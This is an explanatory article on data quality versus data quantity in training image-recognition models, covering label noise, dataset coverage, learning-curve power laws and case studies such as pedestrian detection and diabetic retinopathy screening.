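# Data quality versus data quantity in machine learning, and when more annotated images stop helping

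## What do "more data" and "better data" mean for a model trained on labelled images?

Image-recognition models learn from pictures with annotations, or labels, such as a class name, a box around an object, or an outline. People usually add these labels, though sometimes a program does. Developers who want a more accurate model can spend money on more data, meaning more annotated pictures, or on better data, meaning a dataset with corrected labels or the kinds of scene it lacked. Each further batch of similar pictures usually improves a model less than the last, so this choice matters more as datasets grow. Computer scientists have argued for years over when to put quality ahead of quantity.

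*The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (Braun, Krebs and colleagues, 2018) describes a collection of images for training pedestrian detectors for cars. The team drove through 31 cities in 12 European countries with a camera behind the windscreen, and annotators drew boxes by hand around more than 238,200 people in about 47,300 images. About 40,200 of the images were taken by day and only 7,100 at night, so a detector trained on the whole collection learns mostly from daylight.

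### How a model learns, and how people score it

A model trained on labelled images contains millions of adjustable numbers. For each training image, it produces a guess, such as the probability that a certain patch shows a pedestrian. A formula called the loss measures the gap between the guess and the label as a single number, and the training program adjusts the model's numbers slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this over the whole training set many times.

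Classification models are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled class. The survey *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) gives the formula and its variants. Suppose the model gives an image patch a probability of 0.9 for "pedestrian" and 0.1 for "background". If the label is "pedestrian", the loss is −ln 0.9, about 0.1. If the annotator missed the person and the patch counts as background, the loss is −ln 0.1, about 2.3, which is more than twenty times as large, and training pushes the model away from the correct answer.

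A score on the training images would partly measure memorization, so developers hold some images back. Braun and colleagues put 60% of their images in the training set, 10% in a validation set for picking the best version of each model, and 30% in a test set for the final score. They keep the test annotations private and limit how often outsiders can submit results. They also split the recordings only at moments when the car was moving faster than 7 km/h, because at a red light the same person can appear in many consecutive frames, and a detector trained on some of those frames would find that person easier to detect in the test. Test sets can still contain errors, and *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* documents wrong labels in the test sets of ten benchmarks.

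The score depends on the task. Image classification means naming the main thing in a picture, and it is usually scored by accuracy, the share of test images that the model names correctly. Accuracy is misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. If 95 of 100 street images contain no pedestrian, a model that always answers "none" is 95% accurate but misses every pedestrian.

Object detection means drawing a box around every object and naming each one, so the scorer first has to decide whether a box is close enough. It uses intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted box and the annotator's box share, divided by the area they cover together. Under the rules of one detection contest, *ODOR* (2023), a predicted box counts as correct if its IoU exceeds a set threshold and as a false alarm otherwise. If the annotator's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the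 detector draws the same box five pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 3,500 square pixels and together cover 4,500, so the IoU is 0.78.

Each predicted box has a confidence value, and a developer can choose to accept only the boxes above some cut-off. Precision is the share of accepted boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real people that the accepted boxes mark. Average precision (AP) combines the two over all confidence cut-offs. Suppose a test image shows two pedestrians and the detector returns three boxes: one right (confidence 0.9), one around a lamp post (0.8) and one right (0.7). Accepting only the most confident box gives precision 1 and recall 0.5. Accepting all three gives precision 2/3 and recall 1. Braun and colleagues take eleven evenly spaced recall levels from 0 to 1, find the best precision available at each level or higher, and average the results. In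 this example, six levels get 1 and five get 2/3, so the AP is about 0.85.

Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all the object classes. The survey *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018) says that the score for COCO, a widely used collection of everyday scenes, is also averaged over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. If the last box in the example is the one that is five pixels off, it passes six of the ten thresholds, and the COCO-style score drops from 0.85 to 0.73. The third task, instance segmentation, replaces the box with an outline of the object. The software library Detectron2 scores outlines with the same average precision.

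For pedestrians, Braun and colleagues mostly report the miss rate, which is the percentage of real people that the detector fails to find, averaged over nine false-alarm rates between one per hundred images and one per image.

### What "quality" covers

"More data" is ambiguous because it can mean more images, more boxes or more distinct people. Caltech, an older pedestrian benchmark, has 249,884 images, about five times as many as EuroCity Persons, and more boxes too. But Braun and colleagues estimate that it shows about 2,300 different people, or roughly 125 boxes per person, and a program filled in many of these boxes between hand-drawn ones. Images that repeat what other images already show are called redundant. The EuroCity Persons team kept only one frame every four seconds to limit selection bias, so a substantial share of the boxes show a person who appears only once.

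"Better data" covers several properties that fail in different ways. One is completeness, meaning that annotators have marked every object they should. In one experiment, Braun and colleagues deleted a quarter of the boxes from their training set at random, and the miss rate rose from 9.4 to 11.7. When they instead trained on 75% of the data with the boxes intact, it rose only to 10.0. Both detectors had about the same number of good boxes, but a pedestrian without a box can enter training as an example of background.

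The same experiments also tested incorrect annotations, and they suggest that the type of error matters more than the number of errors. Adding 20% extra boxes at random places in the images changed nothing, but adding 10% extra boxes around things that a half-trained detector had mistaken for people raised the miss rate to 12.7. Annotation errors are called label noise, and these two cases illustrate the usual distinction between random noise, where errors are scattered, and systematic noise, where errors repeat in one direction.

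Labels can also be inconsistent even when each one is correct. Andrew Ng, founder of the Google Brain research lab, described an example in a talk, *The Data-Centric AI Approach With Andrew Ng* (2021). Two annotators at a steel plant marked specks of lubricant on steel sheets, but drew the rectangles differently. Both ways were correct, but the model received two conventions for the same defect. Ng's slides for *The Data-centric AI Approach* list the common disagreements between annotators, which are over the defect's name ("chip" or "scratch"), the size of the box, and whether to draw one box or several.

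Finally, coverage is how fully the dataset includes the kinds of object, place and condition that will appear when the model is used. Braun and colleagues trained detectors on equally large sets of daytime, nighttime or mixed images, and tested each detector on both day and night images.

| Training images | Miss rate by day | Miss rate at night |
|---|---|---|
| Day only | 14.5 | 33.4 |
| Night only | 21.3 | 18.6 |
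| Day and night | 14.6 | 23.1 |

Replacing some daytime images with night ones, without adding any to the total, cut the miss rate at night by ten points and raised it by a tenth of a point by day. Even with perfect labels, the day-only detector would still have missed more at night because of distribution shift, a difference between the images a model is trained on and those it is used on.

A single average can hide such a gap. Daytime scenes hold about 84% of the pedestrians in EuroCity Persons, so the day-only detector's miss rate on a pooled test would be roughly 17 or 18 (miss rates do not average exactly this way). That looks tolerable, even though the detector does much worse at night. MIT's *Data-centric Evaluation* (2023), a lecture for engineers, lists this problem among the common pitfalls of testing. The coverage a dataset needs also depends on its use. The day-only dataset may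 be fine for a delivery robot that works only during office hours.

### A weak claim and a strong one

The argument for quality over quantity comes in two strengths, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

The weak form is the claim that, past some dataset size, money spent on labels or coverage improves accuracy more than money spent on further images of the same kind. It is hard to see how this could be false everywhere, because the gain from similar images shrinks as they accumulate, while a gap in coverage remains until somebody fills it. But that size could be beyond any real team's budget, and whether the claim holds in a particular case depends on price as much as on gain. Another daytime street image may be cheap, while rechecking 238,000 boxes or finding pedestrians in snow at night may be expensive.

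The strong form of the claim is that a small good dataset generally beats a large poor one. This compares whole datasets, at any size, and it needs far more evidence. The pedestrian experiment with deleted boxes supports it, since training on 75% of the data with complete labels beat training on all of the images with a quarter of the boxes missing. But those datasets differed in size by only four to three, and the result doesn't show whether the claim holds at a hundred to one, which is the scale of difference that advocates of volume usually have in mind.

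### The case for volume

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, a 2009 essay by the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, is the best-known argument for more data. Most of it concerns language. It compares the Brown Corpus, a million words of English with carefully hand-corrected grammatical tags, with a trillion-word collection that Google took from web pages, full of misspellings and broken sentences. The researchers judge that the millionfold difference in size outweighs the errors. Their one example from images is a program by James Hays and Alexei Efros that removes an unwanted object from a photograph and fills the hole with pixels from other photographs. The results were poor when the program had thousands of photographs to draw on, but the same algorithm worked well with millions.

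This is direct evidence against the strong form, at least for very large ratios. It bears much less on the weak form, because neither of the larger collections needed annotators. Halevy and colleagues advise against waiting for hand annotation, because it is slow and expensive and experts find it hard to agree. They recommend choosing problems where examples already exist "in the wild", as translations do. They also argue for volume on the basis of coverage, warning that discarding rare events is almost always a bad idea because together those events make up much of what is on the web.

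*On The State of Data In Computer Vision*, a 2021 survey by Emam, Kondrich and colleagues, uses as its main example JFT-300M, Google's internal set of 300 million images, in which about 20% of the labels are wrong. Models trained first on JFT-300M and then adapted to a smaller task did better than models that started from smaller datasets, provided that the two tasks were similar. Accuracy kept rising with the logarithm of the dataset's size despite the wrong labels. How much more a cleaned version would have helped is unknown, because the survey found no study of label noise at that scale. The survey was written at Scale AI, a company that sells annotation, and concluded that human labels remain "indispensable".

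### The case for quality

Ng also has a commercial interest, since he runs Landing AI, which sells software for creating inspection systems from small sets of images. He opened his campaign for "data-centric AI" in March 2021 with a talk and a letter, *Data-Centric AI Development, Part 2*. He wrote that an AI system is code plus data, and that researchers had spent decades improving the code while holding the data fixed. For many applications, especially those with fewer than 10,000 examples, he expected faster progress from improving the data instead. He advised teams to check that annotators label consistently and that the images cover the important cases. Researchers at Stanford's Hazy Research lab had already been arguing in talks since about 2016 that training data, rather than models, would now drive progress.

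Ng added publicity, some rules of thumb and a contest. Bescond, one of the winners, explains in *How I Won the First Data-centric AI Competition* that entrants in the 2021 contest received a fixed model and 1,500 handwritten Roman numerals, and could change only the data, up to a cap of 10,000 images. A 2024 contest, described in Voxel51's *Announcing the Data-Centric AI Competition*, took the idea further by scoring entries by mAP × log(N) / N, where N is the number of images kept. Under that formula, a detector with an mAP of 0.40 from 10,000 images loses to one with an mAP of 0.06 from 1,000. This builds the strong form of the idea into the rules, even though the winning detector would be too inaccurate to use in a car.

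Ng's main example is the steel plant, where a system for spotting 39 types of defect was stuck at 76% accuracy after several teams had tuned the model for months. One of his engineers worked on the data instead and raised accuracy above 90% in about two weeks. The lubricant specks can explain only a little of that gain. They appeared in about 30 of some 10,000 images, and even if the plant weighted all 39 defects equally, completely fixing one type would add less than three points. The rest must have come from other fixes, which Ng did not describe.

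In another letter, *Data-Centric AI Development*, Ng gives a reason why consistency should matter most when data is scarce. Suppose a factory rejects pills whose scratches exceed some length. If all annotators use the same cut-off, the error of a model that learns the cut-off falls in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of examples. If each annotator uses a different one, it falls in proportion to 1/√m. Ignoring constants, an error of 1% takes about 100 consistent examples or 10,000 inconsistent ones. Ng limited this to "some cases" in the 2021 talk, and a single threshold is one of the simplest things a model can learn. The example still gives a mechanism for the strong form, but one that matters less as data grows, since Ng grants in the same letter that with a million examples an algorithm can average over the noise.

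Ng and the Google researchers disagree less than their slogans suggest. Both noticed that annotators contradict one another. Google could work around this with web-scale data, but a factory that has made only a few dozen defective phones cannot. When Ng asked the audience at a manufacturing conference how many images they used, most replied about 50 or fewer (Hou, 2021, *This A.I. entrepreneur is working to bring machine learning to more industries*). The real dispute is about datasets between those extremes, with thousands to millions of images, where a project like EuroCity Persons has to pay for each annotated image.

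In Strickland's interview *Andrew Ng* (2022), for the magazine IEEE Spectrum, Ng took both positions. He said that fifty "thoughtfully engineered" examples can be enough, which is close to the strong form. He also said that collecting more data often helps but gets expensive if a team does it for everything, which is the weak form. When Strickland asked whether the fifty images train a model from scratch, he answered that Landing AI often starts from a pretrained model, one that has already learned from a large general dataset. He called pretraining a small piece of the puzzle, but it still means that someone else had already paid for a large dataset.

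## How does accuracy change as annotated images are added, and why does it level off?

To choose between more images and better ones, a team needs to estimate how much additional images would improve its model. The usual tool is a learning curve, which plots a model's error (or accuracy) against the number of training images. To draw one, researchers train the same kind of model on larger and larger random portions of a dataset and score each version on the same test images. The error nearly always falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly.

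### The power law

A short formula fits most of these curves:

error = a × n^(−c) + e

Here n is the number of training images, a sets the height of the curve, and the exponent c sets how fast the error falls. The constant e is the irreducible error, which more data of the same kind cannot remove. The rest, a × n^(−c), is the reducible error.

Doubling the dataset multiplies the reducible error by 2^(−c) whatever the starting size, so it removes a fraction 1 − 2^(−c) of that error. This is about 29% if c is 0.5, 19% if c is 0.3, and 7% if c is 0.1. Each doubling removes the same fraction of a smaller remaining error, and takes twice as many new images as the one before.

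Suppose a classifier's error, in percent, is 5 + 40 × (n/1000)^(−0.3), where n is the number of annotated images. Every tenfold increase in n almost exactly halves the second term, which is the reducible error, because 10^(−0.3) ≈ 0.501.

| Training images | Reducible error | Total error | Extra images needed for one more point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 45% | about 90 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 25% | about 1,900 |
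| 100,000 | 10 | 15% | about 42,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 | 10% | about 1.1 million |

If each annotated image costs ten cents, raising accuracy by one percentage point costs about $9 at the top of the table and about $110,000 at the bottom. Adding more images can't raise this classifier's accuracy above 95%.

The exponent of 0.3 is realistic for images. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) measured learning curves for translation, language modelling, speech recognition and image classification. For images they used ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained networks on between one and 800 images per class, and for each amount of data they tried many network sizes and kept the best network. The error fell as a power law with c = 0.309, so doubling the data removed about 19% of the error. When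 they counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the model's top five guesses, c rose to 0.488. The exponent therefore depends on the scoring rule as well as the data.

Earlier theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1. Across their four fields, Hestness and colleagues found values between about 0.07 and 0.35. At 0.07, halving the reducible error takes roughly 20,000 times as much data. They also found that better network designs lowered the whole curve without changing its exponent. In the worked example, a new design that cuts the reducible error by 19% reduces error as much as doubling the dataset, so it saves little money at 1,000 images but a great deal at a million.

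The formula doesn't hold at every dataset size. With fewer than about 25 images per class, the ImageNet models did little better than guessing. Hestness and colleagues expected the error to stop falling with enough data, partly because of wrong labels, but they saw this only in toy problems. In all their real tasks, the error was still falling.

### Why the gains shrink

One explanation is that most new images show things the model already handles. *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026) models this mathematically. A learner meets situations one at a time, and its error is the probability that the next situation is one it has not mastered. In the simplest version, the learner masters a situation the first time it appears and never forgets it. The probability that a situation with frequency p has not appeared after n images is then (1 − p)^n, so the error is the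 sum of p × (1 − p)^n over all situations.

The result depends on how common the different situations are. If there are K equally common situations, the error after n images is about e^(−n/K), where e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), so the error falls exponentially toward zero. With 1,000 situations, it is 37% after 1,000 images and 0.7% after 5,000.

In street scenes and shop photographs, a few situations are common and a great many are rare, a pattern called a long tail. Suppose the k-th most common situation has a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+α)), with α > 0. After n images, the training set probably includes every situation whose frequency is above about 1/n, that is, those up to a rank of about n^(1/(1+α)). The rarer situations have a combined frequency proportional to n^(−α/(1+α)), and that is the remaining error. The error curve is therefore a power law, proportional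 to n^(−c), with c = α/(1 + α).

If c = 0.3, α is about 0.43. The tenth most common situation turns up about 1/27 as often as the most common one, and the thousandth about 1/20,000 as often. A team that collects images at random will photograph the most common situation thousands of times before it photographs the thousandth once.

Novikov acknowledges that his model is crude. It has no generalization, so learning to recognize a red bus doesn't help it recognize a blue one, as it would in a real network. He also points out that three different mechanisms produce curves of the same shape, so a power law in experimental results doesn't prove that a long tail caused it. Still, the model helps explain why the error keeps falling for so long. It also suggests that images chosen from the tail should help more than random ones, but that is a claim about coverage and needs its own evidence.

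### Slow gains and true floors

When an accuracy curve looks flat, the gains from adding images may be small or may have stopped. If they are small, the team can estimate what further gains would cost and decide whether they are worth paying for. If the error has reached a floor, more images of the same kind won't reduce it, and the team has to change the labels, the model or the kind of image.

With a small dataset, it is hard to tell a curve that levels off from one that keeps falling. The worked example has a floor of 5%, while the curve error = 45 × (n/1000)^(−0.254) has none. Both give 45% at 1,000 images and 25% at 10,000, and between those sizes they never differ by more than about a quarter of a point, so a team with 10,000 images could not tell which curve it was on. Even at 100,000 images, the errors are 15% and 14%. At ten million, the first curve is at 7.5% and nearing its floor,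 while the second is at 4.3% and still falling.

People nevertheless declare plateaus on much less evidence. *Deep learning to detect macular atrophy in wet age-related macular degeneration* describes a program that outlines damaged areas in eye scans. Its score, which measures overlap with a human's outline on a scale from 0 to 1, levelled off at 0.706 with 80% of the 1,784 training images, and the researchers concluded that the sample was large enough. But going from 80% to 100% adds only a quarter more images. Under a power law with c = 0.3, that would remove about 6.5% of the reducible error, or at most 0.02 on that scale. A gain that small is easy to miss, and under the same law ten times as many scans would still improve the score substantially.

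### A measured curve from Mount Fuji

Bible, Qi and Toyoura (2026), in *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision*, published an unusually complete curve of accuracy against the number of labelled images, and reported the hours of labelling. Their images come from FujiView, a network of public webcams around Mount Fuji that had stored 424,853 frames from 34 cameras by September 2026. The images are free, but a person has to label each one by judging whether the view of the mountain is perfect, clear, cloudy or obscured, or whether the frame is unusable.

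In February and March 2026, 22 people, nearly all of them paid students, produced 23,894 labels in about 55 hours of active work. After the researchers merged repeat votes, dropped unusable frames and set test images aside, 14,049 labelled frames remained for training and choosing the best version of the model. They trained a small network, YOLO11n, on 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of this pool, and repeated the series five times with different random selections. They scored every model on the same 3,720 test frames. The hours below for each subset are its proportional share of the 55.

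| Labels | Accuracy (average of five runs) | Standard deviation between runs | Labelling hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 703 | 61.2% | 2.0 | about 3 |
| 1,405 | 65.0% | 0.9 | about 6 |
| 3,513 | 68.2% | 0.4 | about 14 |
| 7,025 | 70.2% | 0.3 | about 28 |
| 14,049 | 71.0% | 0.2 | about 55 |

Always answering with the most common class would give 40.8% accuracy. Between 703 and 3,513 labels, each additional point of accuracy took about an hour and a half of labelling, but in the last doubling of the labels it took more than 30 hours. Training on a quarter of the labels gave 96% of the final accuracy.

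Unlike the curves that Hestness and colleagues measured, this one seems to be approaching a floor. A power law with c = 0.5 and an irreducible error of 26% passes within 0.3 percentage points of all five averages, whereas any power law without a floor misses at least one of them by more than half a percentage point. Five averages are too few to determine the floor exactly, and values from about 24% to 28% fit nearly as well. But with any of these values, labelling the whole archive in the same way would still leave the model with an error rate of about a quarter.

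The most likely cause of the levelling off is inconsistent labelling. The researchers mixed in 2,010 frames that one of them had labelled earlier, to see how often the students agreed with these reference labels. They agreed on the exact class 49% of the time. When the researchers grouped the classes into good views and poor ones, agreement rose to 90%. Most disagreements were between neighbouring classes. For example, students labelled 59% of the reference's cloudy frames as obscured and only 21% as cloudy. The reference annotator was also inconsistent, and changed 54% of the exact labels when relabelling 232 of the frames three months later.

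The model's 71% is not comparable with the human 49%. About 41% of the test frames show an obscured mountain, the class people agree on most, and the reference frames have a different mix. The test labels are also mostly single votes by the same pool of students, so even a model that judged every view correctly would lose points wherever a student had mislabeled one. The section on label errors discusses how far wrong labels limit measured accuracy in general.

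Bible and colleagues also compared the effect of more labels with that of new ones. They used their current method to retrain an older model on 6,147 frames labelled by one person, and it scored 62.7%. Using the same number of student labels on a new sample of frames, with the old mix of classes, gave 66.2%. Using the full pool of 14,049 gave 70.2%, and switching to the newer YOLO11n network added only 0.7 points.

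Growing the set added 4.1 points, compared with 3.4 from renewing it. But in the main curve, going from 7,025 labels to 14,049 added only 0.8 points. Although the two experiments used different networks, that hardly explains a fivefold difference. The mix of classes is a more likely explanation. The smaller student set copied the old mix and the full pool did not, and the share of cloudy views that the model recognised rose from 32% to 59% between them. If the mix is the reason, much of the 4.1 points came from training on more of the difficult cases, which a count of labels doesn't show.

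The paper lists other limits of the study. The test weeks alternate with training weeks at the same cameras, and 63% of the test frames have a training frame from the same camera within seven days. So the curve measures accuracy on familiar views in familiar seasons, and accuracy could be much lower at a new camera. The study also covered only one family of small networks. With a larger network, the curve might have leveled off at a larger number of images or at a higher accuracy.

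### When the model is too small

The constant e in a fitted curve combines two errors that Novikov's paper treats separately. The first is the lowest error any model could reach from these images and labels. The second is the additional error from using a particular kind of model, which may be too simple to reach that minimum. More data can't remove either, but a bigger or better model can remove the second.

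According to *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), error falls as a power law in the amount of data, the size of the model and the computing used to train it, as long as neither of the other two is the bottleneck. Hestness and colleagues found that model size could be the bottleneck in speech recognition. A network with 1.7 million adjustable numbers stopped improving at about 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million at about 860 hours. A network with 87 million stayed close to the trend for much longer. Testing only the smallest network would have wrongly suggested that more than 170 hours of recordings could not help.

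In *Do We Need More Training Data?*, Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues (2015) worked with PASCAL VOC, then the standard contest for finding objects in photographs. They picked 11 classes with few training images, downloaded new photographs from Flickr and paid online workers to draw boxes around the objects. This gave them 50,772 images, compared with 4,609 in the contest.

The detectors were of the dominant kind before neural networks. Such a detector slides a template, a fixed pattern of edge directions, over the image and scores how well each patch matches it. Since a bus looks different from the front and from the side, each class gets several templates. Accuracy stopped improving at around 100 examples per template and around ten templates per class, so most of the new images had almost no effect on it.

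Zhu and colleagues then redrew the results with a logarithmic axis, on which every tenfold increase in images takes up the same width. The curves that had looked flat were still rising, in roughly straight lines. They extended the steepest one, for motorbikes, and estimated that the detector would need 10^12 pictures of motorbikes to reach an average precision of 95%. So the detectors were still improving with more images, but too slowly to matter in practice.

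The researchers then kept the same edge features but changed how the detector combined them, which showed that the model had been limiting accuracy. A part-based face detector, in which the parts of a face can shift relative to one another, reached an average precision of 91% with fewer than 200 training faces. The templates reached 76% with 900 faces, and by the same kind of extrapolation would have needed 10^10 faces to catch up. Some of this gain came from richer annotation, so the comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the better model. The part-based detector also learned from hand-marked facial landmarks, while the templates had only the faces and their viewing angles.

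A model that is too simple can even get worse with more data. A single template trained on only the frontal faces in a set beat one trained on all the faces, because the side views blurred the second template. The frontal template also made fewer mistakes on the full training set (470 against 900). Some off-the-shelf detectors also lost accuracy as Zhu and colleagues added images, until the researchers adjusted the setting that limits how closely a detector fits its examples. They concluded that the field needed better models to make use of big datasets.

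In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) trained a deep neural network on 10, 30, 100 and 300 million images from JFT-300M, Google's collection of web images with noisy, machine-made labels. They then adapted each version to detect objects in COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of images roughly tripled, a logarithmic gain with no sign of a plateau.

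A network first trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million images scored 34.3 mAP on COCO, and one first trained on JFT-300M, which has about 250 times as many images, scored 36.7. The gain from the larger dataset also depended on the size of the network, at 1.87 points with 50 layers and about 3 with 152. An earlier study of 100 million Flickr photographs had found a plateau, which Sun and colleagues attributed mainly to its smaller networks, though the Flickr labels were also noisier and the pictures less varied. They thought their own figures were underestimates, since one training run took two months and they had no time to tune the settings.

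Hestness and colleagues found the logarithmic curve curious because their own curves followed power laws. The two shapes are hard to tell apart over a 30-fold range in the number of images. The logarithmic curve can't hold indefinitely, because accuracy would eventually exceed 100%.

*Scaling Vision Transformers* (Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021) applied the same approach to three billion machine-labelled images, with networks from five million to two billion adjustable numbers. Whether a network gained from more images again depended on its capacity. The smallest network had the same error at every dataset size. In a test that gave it only ten labelled examples of each ImageNet class after training, a mid-sized network's error levelled off at 27% with 30 million training images and reached 19% with the larger sets. The largest networks still improved between one billion and three billion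 images.

Zhai and colleagues also found the clearest sign of a floor on error. A plain power law relating error to computing failed at the largest amounts of computing, so they had to add a constant to it. Even for a network of unlimited size, their formula predicts some errors on ImageNet. Their best network reached 90.45% accuracy there, but it only narrowly beat its predecessors on a re-labelled version of the test, which the researchers read as a sign that ImageNet was close to its limit as a test. On a harder test of objects in odd positions, it beat an earlier Google network by a large margin, so a plateau on one test need not appear on another.

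All of these images had machine-made labels and were used only for pretraining. The results are good evidence that vision models don't stop learning at some fixed dataset size, but weaker evidence that a team should pay people to annotate another 100,000 street scenes, where each image costs thousands of times more.

More recent work has qualified the part about volume. In *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation*, Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues (2026) trained networks without labels, by having one network match another's output for different views of the same image. They fixed the training budget, meaning the total number of times an image is shown to the network, and compared using many images a few times each with using fewer images more often. On ImageNet, halving the number of images lowered accuracy by 4.65 points at a budget of 100 million. On Maxar, a collection of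 51 million satellite image tiles, training on a random 1.5% of the tiles beat training on the whole collection by 3.1 points at a budget of 200 million. For driving scenes from the company Waymo, the number of images hardly mattered.

The difference probably comes from redundancy, since satellites photograph the same places repeatedly, while ImageNet's curators collected distinct objects. The size of the satellite effect depends on how the networks are scored, and under a second scoring method the small Maxar set led by only 0.76 points. The experiments also kept the computing budget equal, so they don't show what the full collection would do for a much larger network with far more computing. Even so, the steady gains from 10 million to 300 million web images do not necessarily extend to every kind of picture.

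Larger models don't remove every error either. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, with language components ranging from one billion to 72 billion adjustable numbers. The study tracked how each series of models did on each question. In about 31% of these pairings, the models were right less than a fifth of the time and hardly improved with more size or image detail. Yet the average error on many groups of questions fitted a curve with no floor. The study did not vary the number of training images, so it doesn't directly show the effect of more annotation, but it shows that a smooth average can hide cases that hardly improve.

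### The plateau in eye photographs

The results from Google's web images don't show whether the same pattern holds for expert labels. The most cited evidence on that comes from *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, in which Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) trained a network to detect diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, in photographs of the retina. They used 128,175 photographs, each graded three to seven times by members of a panel of 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees.

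To see how much data they needed, they trained networks on random subsets of the training photographs, ranging from about 200 to 103,698 images. They set each network to catch 97% of the patients who needed a referral, and measured its specificity, the share of the other patients it correctly cleared. They reported that performance levelled off at about 60,000 images, of which about 17,000 showed disease that needed referral. People have since quoted 60,000 as the number of images such a system needs.

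A later review, *Technical and imaging factors influencing performance of deep learning systems*, gives the individual points. Relative specificity was 38% with 207 photographs, 61% with 2,073, 77% with 10,369, 91% with 31,109 and 100% with 51,849, then varied between 96% and 100% as more were added. In the original chart, each point is the specificity at that size divided by the specificity at the largest size, so the last point is 100% by definition. The review lists these numbers as plain specificity, which would make 100% a perfect score.

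The curve clearly flattens, but slow gains are still possible. On one of the study's separate test sets, the finished system had a specificity of about 93% at a similar setting, which leaves about seven points of error. Even if all of that error were reducible, with c = 0.3, doubling the photographs from 52,000 to 104,000 would gain only a little over one point, which would be hard to detect when the measured scores vary by three or four. The flat stretch also covers just one doubling, and every network in the experiment was the same size, with 22 million adjustable numbers. A larger network might have levelled off later, as the larger speech networks did at Baidu.

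Gulshan and colleagues wrote that more varied photographs, from new clinics, might still improve accuracy after the curve had flattened. Their test photographs for this experiment came from the same pool as the training ones, so the plateau shows only what more pictures from the same clinics would add.

A second experiment varied the number of grades per photograph. Giving each training photograph more than one grade did not improve the network. But when the photographs used for scoring had one grade each instead of all the available grades, which averaged 4.5, the same network's measured performance was 36% lower. Gulshan and colleagues advised spending extra grading effort on the photographs that measure performance. A learning curve scored against inaccurate labels can level off early because of the scoring, regardless of what the model has learned.

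Training on 60,000 images has turned out not to be necessary. A 2019 study, *Deep Learning Fundus Image Analysis for Diabetic Retinopathy and Macular Edema Grading*, matched or beat two other groups' results on the same decision with a similar network and less than a quarter as many training images. The researchers credited their image preparation and a deliberately balanced training set, with as many severe cases as they could find. They tested on their own private photographs, so the comparison is loose. But the balanced set plausibly explains why they needed fewer images, since most photographs in a random sample of screening patients show healthy eyes.

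## How much do wrong and missing labels hurt?

A learning curve shows how much more images help if label quality stays the same. *Label Convergence* (Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst, 2024) cites estimates that 8% to 38% of the labels in real-world datasets, mostly for image classification, are wrong. The pattern of the errors matters at least as much as that percentage. Random errors make the dataset behave like a smaller one, and more images can make up for them. But if the labels are repeatedly wrong in the same way, the model learns a wrong rule, and more images with the same errors won't correct it.

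### Random errors shrink the dataset

Take a model that sorts images into two classes, and annotators who pick the wrong class for a share h of the images, at random. Any rule that the model might learn has a true error R, the share of images it gets wrong. The rule disagrees with the labels in two situations. Either the rule is wrong and the label is right, which happens for (1 − h) × R of the images, or the rule is right and the label is wrong, which happens for h × (1 − R). Together these make

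disagreement = h + (1 − 2h) × R

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, traces this result to Angluin and Laird, who proposed the random-flip model in 1988. As long as h is below one half, the better of two rules still disagrees less with the labels, so a program that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements will find a good one if it has enough images. The noise makes the search harder because it shrinks every difference between rules by the factor 1 − 2h. At h = 0.2, rules with true errors of 5% and 10% disagree with the labels on 23% and 26% of the images, which reduces the gap from five points to three.

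The number of examples needed to tell two rates apart grows with the inverse square of the gap between them. If the gap shrinks to 0.6 of its size, the number of images needed rises by a factor of 1/0.36, or about 2.8. In general, n noisy labels are about as useful as n × (1 − 2h)^2 clean ones.

This scaling comes from a bound and is not an exact law. Angluin and Laird proved that the following number of images is enough:

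n ≥ 2 × ln(2H/δ) / (ε² × (1 − 2h)²)

Here H is the number of candidate rules, ε is the acceptable error rate, and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. With 1,000 candidate rules and 5% for both ε and δ, the formula gives about 8,500 images with clean labels and 23,500 with h = 0.2. A learner may need far fewer, and Laird later proved a tighter bound that grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². The proof assumes that one of the candidate rules is perfectly correct and that every image is equally likely to get a wrong label. Neither assumption holds for neural networks trained on real annotators' labels, so the formula is best used for rough budgeting.

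It agrees surprisingly well with one experiment. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks on far worse labels than any annotation team would produce. They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added a number of randomly labelled images for each one. On MNIST, a small set of handwritten digits, a network still got over 90% of the test digits right with 100 random labels for every clean one. In that mixture, the correct digit gets 11 of every 101 labels and each wrong digit gets 10. With ten random labels per clean one, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, was about 85%. With five, the correct class was among a network's top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet images.

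Rolnick and colleagues attribute this to the effects of the random labels roughly canceling out. The training program adjusts a network after each batch of images, 128 at a time in most of their experiments. Within a batch, the random labels push the network in different directions, while the few correct labels push it the same way and add up. Larger batches made the networks more tolerant of noise, which fits this explanation.

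This tolerance requires more images. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels when each came with ten random ones, and 10,000 when each came with fifty, so the whole training set had to grow from 22,000 images to 510,000. By the reasoning above, adding k random labels per clean one shrinks the gaps between rules by a factor of 1 + k, so the total number of images should grow with (1 + k)² and the number of clean ones with 1 + k. Going from ten to fifty should then take 4.6 times as many clean labels, close to the measured five.

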